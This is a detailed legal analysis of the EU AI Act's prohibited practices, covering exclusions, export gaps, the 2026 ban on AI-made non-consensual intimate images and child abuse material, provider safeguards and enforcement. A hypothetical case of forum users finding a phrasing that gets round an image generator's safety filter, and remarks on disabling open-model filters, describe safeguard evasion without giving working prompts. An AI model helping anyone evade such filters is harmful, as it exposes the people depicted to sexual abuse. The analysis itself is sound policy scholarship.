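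For manipulation, the medical exclusion is in recital 29, not in Article 5(1)(a). Under the recital, the bans on manipulation and exploitation should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental illness or physical rehabilitation. The treatment must follow the applicable law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent by the patient or a legal representative.

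Like the sentence on lawful evaluation in recital 31, this is a reminder, not an exception, so a hospital cannot defend a manipulative system merely by calling it medical. Proper treatment will rarely meet the conditions of the ban, since it should not manipulate patients or cause them significant harm. The ban could still apply if a therapy chatbot used hidden techniques that seriously harmed a psychiatric patient. The mention of a legal representative is less reassuring, because residents of an institution may depend on that representative as much as on the staff.

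### National security and defence

The exclusion in Article 2(3) is much broader than any exception in Article 5. The Act, including all ten prohibitions, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency, or a private company working for it, may therefore use live facial recognition without the approval or the impact assessment that the Act requires of the police.

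The word "exclusively" provides some protection. If an army lends its facial recognition system to the police, even temporarily, the European Commission applies the Act to the police's use. A company that offers one system for both intelligence work and policing must also comply, as must Europol and Frontex, the Union's agencies for police cooperation and border control.

Governments cannot decide for themselves what national security means. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice described it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, above all against activities such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country. The Court has since held that national security does not cover road safety or the organisation of the courts, and a government could hardly extend it to a peaceful Pride march.

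*Privacy International* (2020) concerned a United Kingdom requirement that telecommunications companies give its intelligence agencies bulk data on their customers' communications. The government argued that EU privacy rules did not apply because national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The Court held that a state's wish to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable", and that the EU rules covered these companies because the state was making them process data.

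This case law is of limited use for the AI Act. It prevents a state from invoking national security to avoid an EU law that applies to it, but the AI Act excludes purely national security uses. The Court also accepted in *La Quadrature du Net* that the same privacy rules do not cover surveillance that a state carries out directly, without imposing duties on telecommunications companies. If an intelligence service operates its own cameras, people may have to rely on the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

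The lawmakers can reply that Article 4(2) TEU left them little choice, since it reserves national security to the member states. This is a good reason to exclude the agencies themselves, but a less convincing one for private companies, because *Privacy International* shows that EU law may regulate what companies do even when they serve national security. The Union could probably have restricted the companies that sell such systems, at least in part.

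### Exporting systems that are illegal in the Union

The bans apply to systems sold or used in the Union, and to foreign systems whose output is used there. They do not apply to exports, so a company in Lyon may sell social scoring software to a government outside the Union, as long as nobody uses the system or its results in the Union. The company may also develop the software in France, because the Act excludes research and development before a product reaches the market.

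In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament proposed applying Article 5 to providers in the Union that sell banned systems abroad. The final Act omits this. The legal reason for caution was that Article 114 TFEU concerns the internal market, and a rule on exports would normally need the treaty article on trade policy as its legal basis. Legislators could have solved this by using a different legal basis or passing a separate law.

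The Union already has such laws. A 2019 regulation bans the export of goods whose only practical use is capital punishment or torture, such as gallows and electric chairs. Another, from 2021, requires licences for some surveillance technology if the buyer might use it for repression, and may cover some facial recognition systems. Under Article 21 TEU, respect for human dignity must also guide what the Union does abroad. The freedom to export is therefore difficult to defend as a necessary limit on the Union's powers.

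Foreign governments might buy the same software elsewhere if the Union banned its export, but the Union did not accept that argument for electric chairs. A general export ban might also block lawful uses of some banned systems abroad. That would be a good reason to require licences, as the Union does for other surveillance technology.

### Which exceptions can proportionality justify?

The strongest defence of the exceptions is that most Charter rights allow proportionate limits. In recital 32, the lawmakers justify the ban on live facial recognition by its effects on private life, freedom of assembly and equal treatment, rather than by any violation of dignity itself. If those are the right grounds for the ban, the exceptions in Article 5(1)(h) only have to meet the usual conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter.

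The exceptions can also protect rights. A trafficked woman has a claim to dignity and freedom, and the Charter requires states to protect life. Under *Gäfgen*, however, such claims cannot justify violating someone else's dignity, so this defence of the exceptions works only if scanning bystanders' faces does not violate their dignity.

That seems right for a short search in a limited area. The camera compares a passer-by's face with a missing child's and finds no match, and the police have no further use for the image. They have not stigmatised the passer-by or made a decision that was hers to make. The limits on time and place are so important because, if cameras identified everyone on every street all the time, people could no longer appear in public without the state knowing where they were. That would put the essence of privacy at risk, and perhaps dignity too.

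Proportionality is therefore a good justification for searching for victims and missing persons and for preventing imminent attacks. It is a weaker justification for searching for suspects, because the danger may have passed and a maximum sentence of four years is a poor guide to how serious a particular case is. Victims have an interest in seeing offenders caught, but a judge would need a much stronger reason to scan a station for someone suspected of an environmental crime than for a murderer who may kill again.

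The same defence covers emotion recognition that keeps a worker from being injured by a machine, or treats a patient who can genuinely refuse. It also covers the exception in Article 5(1)(g), which bans using biometric data to infer people's race or beliefs. The exception lets developers label lawfully acquired face images by ethnic group to check whether their system works equally well for everyone. This serves equality, one of the values behind the ban.

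The defence of the national security exclusion has to come from the division of powers between the Union and its member states, as it does for the Irish and Danish opt-outs. Proportionality does not explain the exclusion, because the Act requires no assessment of necessity there. Neither defence works for exports. The company in Lyon can cite its freedom to conduct a business, but that freedom does not exempt it from the ban at home, and selling the software abroad does nothing to protect the people the software will score.

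## The 2026 ban on AI-made sexual images without consent

The lawmakers left much of the proportionality argument for the bans unstated in 2024, but spelled it out in 2026, when they extended the list for the first time. The two new bans concern AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Their wording also makes the legality of a general image generator depend on how well its provider has protected it against misuse, which is new.

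### Grok and the amendment of the Act

In late December 2025, the social network X gave its chatbot, Grok, an image-editing tool, and users began making and posting sexualised pictures of real women and girls. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that by early January Grok was producing about 6,700 such images an hour, dozens of them involving children. X later limited the feature to paying subscribers and, in some countries, blocked pictures of real people in "revealing clothing".

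The Commission opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, explain why existing law was not enough. The DSA applied to Grok because X had built the chatbot into its platform, but it may not apply to a separate "nudification" app, which turns ordinary photographs into nudes. The AI Act required people to label deepfakes, which does not stop anyone from making them, and the Commission had conceded that the Act's original bans did not cover sexual deepfakes.

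The EU was already negotiating a law to which a ban could be added. The European Commission had proposed this law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. France and Spain suggested adding a ban in comments that the Council compiled on 11 February 2026. Child protection groups also saw an opportunity to secure a ban, according to Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM*.

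Other governments were less sure that the ban belonged in this law, according to the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Finland opposed new prohibitions because they could delay the postponements that companies were waiting for. Belgium supported the aim but wanted no delay, and said it would look closely at the Council lawyers' conclusions. Ireland was in favour, provided the drafting was careful. The Council still added the ban to its negotiating position, with support from Germany and Slovakia according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. The Council adopted that position on 13 March and the Parliament its own on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May and signed the law on 8 July, less than five months after the French and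 Spanish drafts.

According to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*, those drafts would have banned systems intended to make sexual content "in violation of the dignity, sexual integrity or consent of natural persons". Because of the "or", an official could have found a violation of dignity even where the person shown had agreed to the image. An adult performer who licensed her own likeness might have lost her business because someone else thought the images violated her dignity. The final ban depends on consent and does not mention dignity, so officials do not apply dignity as a test, although it is one of the Union's values and a reason for the ban.

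### What the two bans cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 5(1)(ba) to the Act. The provision covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It must also relate to making that particular material, so a woman who once posed nude has not agreed to a new AI-made picture of herself.

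The word "realistic" in the ban applies to the person depicted, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a prime minister riding a dragon even though the scene is impossible. It does not cover cartoon nudes. Changing the background of an existing intimate photograph is also allowed under the ban, because it exposes nothing further. Doctors may use AI to depict a patient who cannot consent, for example in an emergency, if medical and data protection law allow it.

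An app may still make intimate images of people who agree. But the lawmakers expect its provider to have a reliable way to collect and prove consent, so having the user tick a box marked "I have permission" would probably not be enough.

Article 5(1)(bb), on child sexual abuse material, takes its definitions from a 2011 directive and has no exception for consent. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that it applies even to fictional children. The exception for people who act with a right under national law covers police investigations and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A provider cannot easily find out whether its model produces abuse material without trying to produce some. But because the exception depends on national law, a test that is lawful in one member state could be a crime in another.

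Unlike the ban on manipulation, neither ban requires significant harm. Under (ba), the person's lack of consent is enough, even if nobody else ever sees the picture. This ban therefore follows the idea of dignity as autonomy more closely than the manipulation ban does, even though the Commission explains the manipulation ban in those terms.

The ban only partly follows from respect for human dignity. Seck and Maier observed during the negotiations that many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis and might not be covered. The final law confirms this by excluding realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Yet a woman whose colleagues pass around a fake picture of her in a bikini may feel just as humiliated as she would by a fake nude, and she did not consent to the bikini picture either. A fairly good practical reason for drawing the line there is that providers can build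 a filter around a clear list of body parts.

### Safeguards as part of the definition

A new paragraph, Article 5(1a), limits both bans. A provider breaks them only by placing a system on the market or putting it into service in one of two situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

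A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency does not break them if its software unexpectedly returns a nude of a real actress, or if it makes lawful pictures with a badly protected system. Heinz and Batista Cabanas overstate the rule when they write that developers of large models are directly responsible if people use those models to make such images.

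Article 5(1a) allows safeguards to make a system lawful, whereas the argument for the original bans in recital 28 works only if no safeguard can make the banned practices acceptable. The two are compatible if one separates the image from the tool. No filter or documentation makes it acceptable to generate a nude image of a colleague without their consent, and a deployer who sets out to do so cannot rely on safeguards as a defence. Safeguards matter only to whether a provider shares responsibility for what someone else does with a system that has many proper uses.

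The Commission had already taken this approach in its Guidelines on manipulation, which exempt providers who took appropriate steps against incidental harm. In 2026, lawmakers added the idea to Article 5. For general image generators, the rule resembles the requirements for high-risk systems more than a traditional ban, since a company can comply by testing and improving its product.

### The reasoning in recitals 10 to 16

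| | Recital 28 of the AI Act (2024) | Recitals 10 to 16 of the Digital Omnibus on AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Union values | Dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law | "Certain Union values", with dignity named separately as at risk |
| Charter rights | Four examples, without article numbers | Eight provisions, by number |
| Effect on other people's freedoms | Not discussed | Admitted and defended as proportionate |
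| Legal basis of the law | Articles 114 and 16 TFEU | Article 114 TFEU |

In recital 10, the European Parliament and Council say the practices in Article 5 "contradict certain Union values and violate certain fundamental rights", without specifying which values. "Certain" is more accurate than the full list of values in recital 28, because it is hard to see how a fake nude contradicts the rule of law. But recital 10 describes the Article 5 practices as a whole. In recital 11, the lawmakers give more specific reasons for the new prohibitions. They call intimate material made without consent "sexual violence and abuse", in particular against women, and name dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life among the rights at severe risk.

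The lawmakers then list the Charter provisions in recital 14: dignity (Article 1), physical and mental integrity (Article 3(1)), the prohibition of torture and degrading treatment (Article 4), private life (Article 7), data protection (Article 8), non-discrimination (Article 21), equality between women and men (Article 23) and the rights of the child (Article 24). Article 4 is surprising because courts reserve it for severe cases and allow no exceptions to it. The lawmakers do not explain why it applies, but presumably they had in mind the duty of states to protect people from degrading treatment by others.

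Equality is easier to connect with the ban. Heinz and Batista Cabanas report that 99% of deepfake victims are women and girls. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), policy specialists at AlgorithmWatch, describe a "silencing effect" that keeps victims from taking part in democratic life. This resembles the "invisibility" that the Court of Justice condemned in *Commission v Hungary*, and the comparison fits this ban better than most of the other bans. Women who withdraw from public life because of fake nudes become less visible in the sense the Court meant, although the people responsible are mostly private individuals and not a state.

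In recital 14, the lawmakers also argue that the bans' restrictions on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business meet the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. They say the restrictions have a basis in law, serve the general interest and other people's rights, and respect the essence of both freedoms. They call the restrictions proportionate because the ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and because providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

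This argument is better than the one in recital 28 because a court can check it step by step. It also correctly treats dignity as a reason for the ban, and the freedoms that the ban restricts are ones the Charter allows lawmakers to limit.

However, the lawmakers merely state that the essence of free expression is intact, and they do not discuss whether a milder measure would have worked. Satire is the obvious difficulty. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted apps to obtain consent from the real people they depict, except in art and satire. The final ban has no such exception for realistic images, so a satirist may not publish a lifelike AI-made nude of a minister, however political the point. The restriction is probably proportionate, since the satirist can still draw the minister or make a fake video of him clothed, but the lawmakers do not make that argument in the recitals.

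In the original Act, the lawmakers used Article 16 TFEU as a legal basis only for the rules on police uses. They did not use it for the new bans, even though nudification software processes photographs of real people and data protection is among the rights they list. The Irish and Danish opt-outs therefore do not affect the new bans.

With Article 114 as their only legal basis, the bans have to serve the internal market. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann report that national rules on sexual deepfakes still vary widely, which is better evidence of diverging laws than the Commission offered for social scoring in 2021. But most of those differences concern what people may do with images rather than what software a company may sell, and the lawmakers do not mention the differences in these recitals. They say that the bans will clarify the obligations of providers and deployers and so address "implementation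 challenges". This also explains why the bans are in a simplification law.

### An image generator with a filter that users evade

A company in Tallinn runs a general image generator on its website, mainly for advertisers. A filter refuses requests to undress real people. Before the launch, testers tried 10,000 times to get round it and succeeded 12 times, and no wording worked reliably. Three months later, members of an online forum find an indirect phrasing that works seven times out of ten.

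The company did not intend this, so only the second situation in Article 5(1a) can apply. After what happened with Grok, any provider of an image generator can foresee that people will try to make such images. The result is now reproducible, and a cleverly worded request is not a technical modification. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on the company's safeguards.

Recital 12 gives examples of what the company could do: remove certain images from the training data, train the model to refuse, check both the requests and the finished pictures, watch for abusive accounts and let victims report images. The measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" work, so the company should keep its test results. They must also account for foreseeable ways round the filter. Once the company learns of the forum's trick, it must take reasonable steps to stop it.

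| What happens | Does the company in Tallinn break the ban? |
|---|---|
| It launches without any filter | Yes |
| It launches with up-to-date safeguards, and 12 of 10,000 attempts succeed | Probably not |
| It blocks the forum's trick within two days and tests similar wordings | Probably not |
| It ignores reports of the trick for two months | Very probably |
| It advertises the generator as a way to see anyone naked | Yes, because that shows its intended purpose |
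| Somebody retrains a stolen copy to undress people and sells it | No, but the seller does |

The second row is open to dispute because Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users made a million attempts a day, a filter that stopped 99.9% of them would still let through 1,000 images, and the people shown in them could reasonably say the filter was not reliable. The recital cannot override the article, but it is a sensible guide to what "reliably" means, because requiring perfection would outlaw every capable image generator. The number of successful attempts should still count, and a provider with millions of users can reasonably be expected to do more than a small one.

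The company in the fourth row could also argue that its later inaction breaks no ban. For providers, the ban covers placing a system on the market or putting it into service, which normally means first supply, and the company's safeguards were adequate then. That reading would make the words about correcting "observed or reported misuse" almost pointless, so an authority should reject it, at least for a company that still controls the system and offers it to new customers every day.

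### Are "reasonable" safeguards too vague?

Seck and Maier complained in March 2026 that the negotiating texts did not say which measures would be sufficient. They wanted providers to explain their safeguards in enough detail for outside experts to test them. The final law lists possible measures but does not require companies to let outsiders check them. On 2 December, the Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans and opened them for comment until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). Companies therefore had to comply before the guidelines were final.

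Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a fixed list of measures would be out of date as soon as users found a way round them. Providers of AI systems are professionals who can follow the state of the art. Still, if an authority fined a company in the first months of the ban for a filter that most of its competitors also used, the authority would have trouble showing that the company could have foreseen the fine.

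The vagueness also encourages companies to block too much. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights and human rights groups, warns that they will block sexual health information and lawful material by consenting adults. A provider risks the Act's highest fine for blocking too little, but the bans contain no penalty for blocking too much. Providers could check consent instead, but Seck and Maier note that having to prove their identity may endanger people, sex workers in particular. The lawmakers left lawful nudity outside the ban, but a provider can still refuse all nudity, and many will. This is the most serious objection on grounds of free expression, because the filters that companies build may be disproportionate even if the text of the law is proportionate.

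### Overlap with criminal law

Slovenia warned during the negotiations against duplicating existing EU law. From 2027, a directive on violence against women will require member states to make it a crime to produce sexual deepfakes and then make them accessible to the public. Child sexual abuse material is already illegal throughout the Union.

The usual reply is that criminal law deals with the person who made the image, while the new bans deal with whoever supplied the software. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here" and that lawmakers were therefore targeting the technology. Where the two kinds of law overlap, member states may not punish anyone twice for the same conduct, a rule restated in recital 15.

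The ban may not cover private individuals, and this gap may be a bigger problem than the overlap. Alexandersson writes that even they may no longer use AI to make such images, but the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a nude image of a classmate may therefore not be a deployer. If he keeps the image or shows it to one friend, he may also escape the new offence, which requires him to make it accessible to the public. An authority could rely on the Court's reasoning in *Ryneš* that an activity is no longer purely personal once it is directed at somebody outside the home. But that case concerned data protection law, and member states would protect the classmate more securely by making it a crime to produce the image.

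### Open models

Developers of open models publish the "weights", the numbers a model has learned, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The Act exempts much open-source software from its rules but, as Alexandersson notes, not from Article 5. The bans apply to AI systems, and it is unclear whether publishing weights alone, without an app, counts as supplying one.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that whoever removes a model's protections should be liable, rather than the original developer. The final law mostly follows this approach. Someone who retrains an open model to undress people and offers the result becomes the provider of a prohibited system. The original developer is not liable if the misuse required "significant technical modification". Under recital 12, authorities may also consider how a system was released when they decide what corrections are reasonable, which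 matters because a developer cannot repair a copy on someone else's computer.

But deleting one line of code to switch off a filter is hardly a significant modification. The developer of such a system would need to build protection into the model itself, for example by leaving nude images out of the training data. This makes open models more expensive to build and worse at some lawful tasks, such as drawing anatomy, but it doesn't make them illegal. A developer who releases a model permanently can reasonably be asked to take more care beforehand.

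### A ban inside a simplification law

EDRi and its partners accept that the harm is severe but argue the lawmakers used the wrong procedure. Under Article 112, the Commission reviews the list of bans every year, and a proposal from that review would have allowed time to consult the people affected. Instead, the negotiators added the bans to a law that also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. EDRi suspects a popular ban made the rest of the package look better than it was.

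The objection is legally weak. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list, but the Parliament and the Council can still amend the Act at other times. The new bans would probably also have passed the Commission's test for additions to the list, since existing law left a gap. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that the omnibus was "an opportunity" to close it. Waiting for another proposal would have left the apps legal for longer.

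Politically, EDRi has a point. A proper impact assessment could have supplied what recital 14 lacks, such as evidence on milder measures and excessive filtering. It might also have shown whether the ban would work. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the Union the day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge a law, and the Commission has used the DSA to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of these apps.

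EDRi also asks why lawmakers banned this harm within months but still allow companies to export prohibited systems and authorities to use emotion recognition on migrants. The people in Grok's pictures had a strong claim to protection. An asylum seeker whose face an official scans for signs of lying has one too, but no comparable scandal has forced lawmakers to consider her claim.

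## Enforcement: product-safety authorities for rights-based bans

The AI Act leaves most enforcement of the bans to market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether products such as toys, lifts and machinery comply with EU rules. They can order a company to fix a product or take it off the market. Governments did not create this system to judge harm to a person's dignity, so it may not suit bans that lawmakers justified by appealing to values and rights.

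### What rights-based bans would seem to require

If the law bans a practice because it wrongs people, one would expect a person who has been wronged to have a remedy of her own, in addition to any fine on the company. One would also expect the authority enforcing the ban to be independent of the government, to understand fundamental rights, and to act against public bodies as well as companies. It should not excuse a breach because the product creates jobs or saves money.

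Article 47 of the Charter entitles anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated to an effective remedy before an independent and impartial court. In *Egenberger* (2018), a dispute about a church organisation that wanted to hire a Christian, the Court of Justice held that people can rely on this article directly, even against a private employer.

But Article 47 guarantees a court, not an independent inspector. The treaties require independent authorities only for data protection, in Article 8(3) of the Charter and Article 16 TFEU. In 2010, the Court of Justice ruled against Germany because regional governments could scrutinise the authorities that supervised companies' use of data. It considered the mere risk of political influence enough. Since the bans on three police uses of AI rest on Article 16 TFEU, there is a good argument that an equally independent authority must supervise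 them. The treaties do not require this for the bans on social scoring or manipulation.

EU law requires that courts be able to review what public bodies do when they apply it, but no treaty article obliges a state to let a product-safety authority fine its police.

The demand that nobody weigh breaches against economic benefits comes mainly from critics such as Smuha and colleagues, who want the law to give rights a special status. An authority may not declare a banned system lawful because it is profitable, but it may decide which cases to pursue first and consider a company's finances when setting a fine.

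### The national authorities

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. Under Article 70, every member state must have at least one market surveillance authority that exercises its powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Its staff must have an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection and fundamental rights.

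Formally, this goes some way towards a rights-based system. But data protection law gives its authorities much firmer guarantees of independence. For example, they control their own staff, and their members can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The Act requires such authorities for certain high-risk systems, including those used by police and border guards, but not for the bans. A state could therefore apparently have a supervisor with firmer guarantees of independence for a permitted police system than for a prohibited one. The independence requirement in Article 16 TFEU is a reason to reject that result for the police bans.

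Denmark, for example, divides supervision of the bans among several authorities. According to *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, a guide from the Danish agency for digital government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), that agency supervises the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition. The data protection authority supervises the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation, and the body that administers the courts is also responsible for part of the supervision.

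The two bans that went to the data protection authority rest partly on Article 16 TFEU, so the division makes legal sense. Giving social scoring to the digital agency is more awkward, because the agency also runs online services for the Danish state, including the citizens' portal borger.dk, and publishes guides to using AI. This doesn't show that it is biased, but a resident complaining about her city's software might prefer an authority with no part in digitising the public sector.

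### What the AI Office took over in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI gave the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems. The first covers systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks, such as a large language model) where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second covers systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions, such as AI in medical devices and certain other products, and systems used in the administration of justice.

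The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but supervises a deployer only if it belongs to the same corporate group:

| AI system | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises an outside deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that trained its general-purpose model | AI Office | National authority |
| A companion app built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
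| Grok, as part of the social network X | AI Office | National authority |
| A city's scoring software from a small local firm | National authority | National authority |

The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, supervises the Union's own bodies, such as Europol.

The Digital Omnibus gives two reasons for this split in recitals 31 and 32. The Commission already supervises general-purpose models and the largest platforms, and a fault in one of these systems can affect people in every member state. But the split can divide a single case between authorities. If a company sells emotion recognition built on its own model and a bank uses it on its staff, the AI Office has to deal with the seller and a national authority with the bank. A national authority that suspects a breach by the seller can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office has up to four months to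 say whether it will.

For systems within large platforms, recital 32 also makes the "first point of entry" the risk assessments that platforms write under the Digital Services Act. This suits the ban on sexual images better than the ban on social scoring, because safeguards can make a general image generator lawful but cannot make social scoring lawful. The AI Office may still investigate a suspected breach directly.

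The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises, bring in outside experts and order a company to explain its system. If a company refuses to cooperate or to stop a breach, the Office can impose a payment for each day of delay. The limit appears to be 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 a day for a company with annual turnover of €2 billion.

The AI Office is independent of national governments, which helps when a government has close ties to a company. But it is part of the Commission, and the Act defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission. The Commission also has the task of promoting AI in Europe.

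In Osborne Clarke's text, the detailed procedural rights belong to the company under investigation, which sees the preliminary findings, has access to the file and can ask the Court of Justice to cancel a fine. A person who complained about the company has no comparable role. In proceedings against the Union's own bodies, by contrast, the European Data Protection Supervisor must involve complainants "closely" in the case.

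The AI Office can also end an investigation by accepting commitments. For example, a company under investigation for a manipulative chatbot might promise to remove the chatbot's pleas and submit to regular tests. If these commitments would ensure compliance, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case without finding a breach.

This may protect future users sooner than a long dispute would, but it leaves past users without an official finding to cite if they sue. In *Gasorba* (2017), a competition case about Spanish petrol stations, the Court held that national courts could still examine conduct covered by a commitment decision and had to treat the Commission's preliminary assessment as evidence. A similar rule would make sense here.

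### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €140 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the higher figure is €35 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

| Who breaks the ban | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
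|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | €2 billion | €140 million | €140 million |
| Large company | €400 million | €28 million | €35 million |
| Small mid-cap company | €60 million | €4.2 million | €35 million |
| Medium-sized company | €50 million | €3.5 million | €3.5 million |
| Union body | Not relevant | Not relevant | €1.5 million |
| City or national police force | Not relevant | Not relevant | Depends on national law |

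The third and fourth rows show that a growing firm's maximum fine for breaching Article 5 may, oddly, rise tenfold when it hires its 250th employee. This is because the Digital Omnibus gave "small mid-caps" the lower figure for most breaches of the Act, but not for breaches of Article 5. A small mid-cap is a company that has outgrown the definition of a medium-sized one but has fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. An authority still has to keep the fine proportionate, so a fine of more than half a company's annual turnover would seldom be right.

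Besides intention and negligence, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, what damage they suffered and what the company gained. Article 99 also requires member states to take into account the economic viability of smaller firms. Economic interests enter the system most clearly here, but they affect only the penalty. A start-up may deserve a smaller fine than a large company for the same manipulation, but it must still end the practice.

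Each state decides how far authorities may fine its public bodies, so one state could allow a fine of up to €35 million for a city's social scoring while its neighbour allows none. Fining a city takes money from residents whom the score may already have harmed, but the lawmakers did not consider this a sufficient reason to exempt the Union's own bodies from fines. Where a city cannot be fined, enforcement depends on whether someone can order it to stop.

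None of this money goes to the person wronged. Fines from the AI Office go into the Union's budget.

### One complaint about a city's housing score

Suppose a city ranks applicants for social housing with machine-learning software that it bought from a local company. The software uses family size and income, but also parking tickets, overdue library books and the number of calls to the city's helpline. A mother of two falls from 40th place on the waiting list to 900th, mainly because of the library books and the calls. The ban on social scoring very probably applies, because those data come from contexts unrelated to housing. She wants the city to stop using the score and to give her back her old place.

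Her complaint can stall at seven points:

1. She may never learn about the score. The city's letter gives only her new position. The Act's right to an explanation covers decisions based on listed high-risk systems, and the city may dispute that it applies. A request for her data under data protection law is probably the better way to find out.
2. She may not find an authority. In Denmark, she would write to the digital agency about social scoring but to the data protection authority about crime prediction. If her state has not set up an authority, she has nobody to write to.
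3. The authority may do nothing. Anyone can complain under Article 85, even someone the system does not affect, but the authority only has to take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work. The Act sets no deadline for a reply and does not expressly entitle her to a decision.
4. The authority may not get the evidence. It can demand documents and inspect premises under general product law, but the Act's explicit rights to see training data and source code apply to high-risk systems.
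5. The authority may hesitate to act against a city, particularly if the ministry above it supports the project. If it does find a breach, it must order a correction or withdrawal within 15 working days at most.
6. The Commission or another state's authority may object to a provisional ban.
7. A court may take years, or refuse to hear her case against the authority.

The fourth point also affects bodies that specialise in rights. Under Article 77, an equality body or ombudsman can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority and, if those are not enough, ask the authority to organise a technical test. But the wording of this power refers to the high-risk systems listed in the Act.

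The equality body in her city would have a good argument for obtaining the documents, because the list includes decisions about essential public benefits and services, which, according to the recitals, include housing assistance. It would make no sense if the city could withhold the documents by arguing that its software was illegal rather than high-risk. A manipulative companion chatbot or a database of scraped faces may not be on the list, in which case a rights body would have to rely on other powers. The market surveillance authority must at least inform such bodies and cooperate with them when it identifies a risk to fundamental rights.

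The Act takes the term "recall" from product law and defines it to include taking a system out of service or disabling it. The authority can therefore switch off a scoring system that a city has already installed, as well as forbid the company to sell more copies.

The sixth point arises under the Union safeguard procedure. If the company and the city ignore the order, the authority can provisionally prohibit the system and must notify the Commission and the other states. For breaches of Article 5, they have 30 days to object instead of the usual three months. If nobody objects, the prohibition counts as justified. Otherwise, the Commission must decide whether it is justified within 60 days of the notification, instead of the usual six months. If the Commission finds that it is, every state must restrict the system. If not, the authority must lift the prohibition.

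These shorter deadlines are one of the few places where the enforcement rules treat the bans as more urgent than the rest of the Act. But they start only once an authority has acted, so an authority could leave a complaint untouched for two years without triggering any of them.

If the authority does nothing, the mother can try to sue it, but national law decides who may bring such a case, within the limits of Article 47. The authority will argue that the Act gave her only a right to complain, which she has already used. Suing the city is more promising. Its decision on her housing application concerns her directly, so she can ask an administrative court to annul it for relying on a banned practice.

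She can also ask for an interim order while the case continues. In *Factortame* (1990), the Court of Justice held that national courts must be able to grant such orders to protect rights under EU law. If the judge refers a question about the ban to the Court of Justice, the answer will normally take more than a year, and without an interim order the family will wait for its flat all that time. The remedy guaranteed by Article 47 therefore comes from the courts. Her complaint to the authority is useful mainly because it could end the scoring for everyone else on the list.

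### Can people sue companies under Article 5?

When the two bans on sexual material took effect, the European Commission said that people and organisations can complain to an authority or enforce the bans "directly in court". The Act does not create a special claim for enforcing them in court. The best support for the Commission's view is a case on quality standards for grapes, *Muñoz* (C-253/00, 2002).

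Muñoz, a Spanish company, sold a grape variety called Superior Seedless. It accused Frumar, a competitor in the United Kingdom, of selling the same variety under other names, contrary to EU rules on labelling fruit. The British inspectorate took no action, so Muñoz sued Frumar. The Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to enforce these rules against a competitor in a civil court. Regulations apply directly and can give people rights that courts must protect. Private claims also help discourage breaches that inspectors find hard to detect.

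The closest parallel would be a lawsuit by a software company that obeys Article 5 against a rival that sells a banned system. Someone harmed by the system must also show that the ban protects her, not just fair competition or the public at large.

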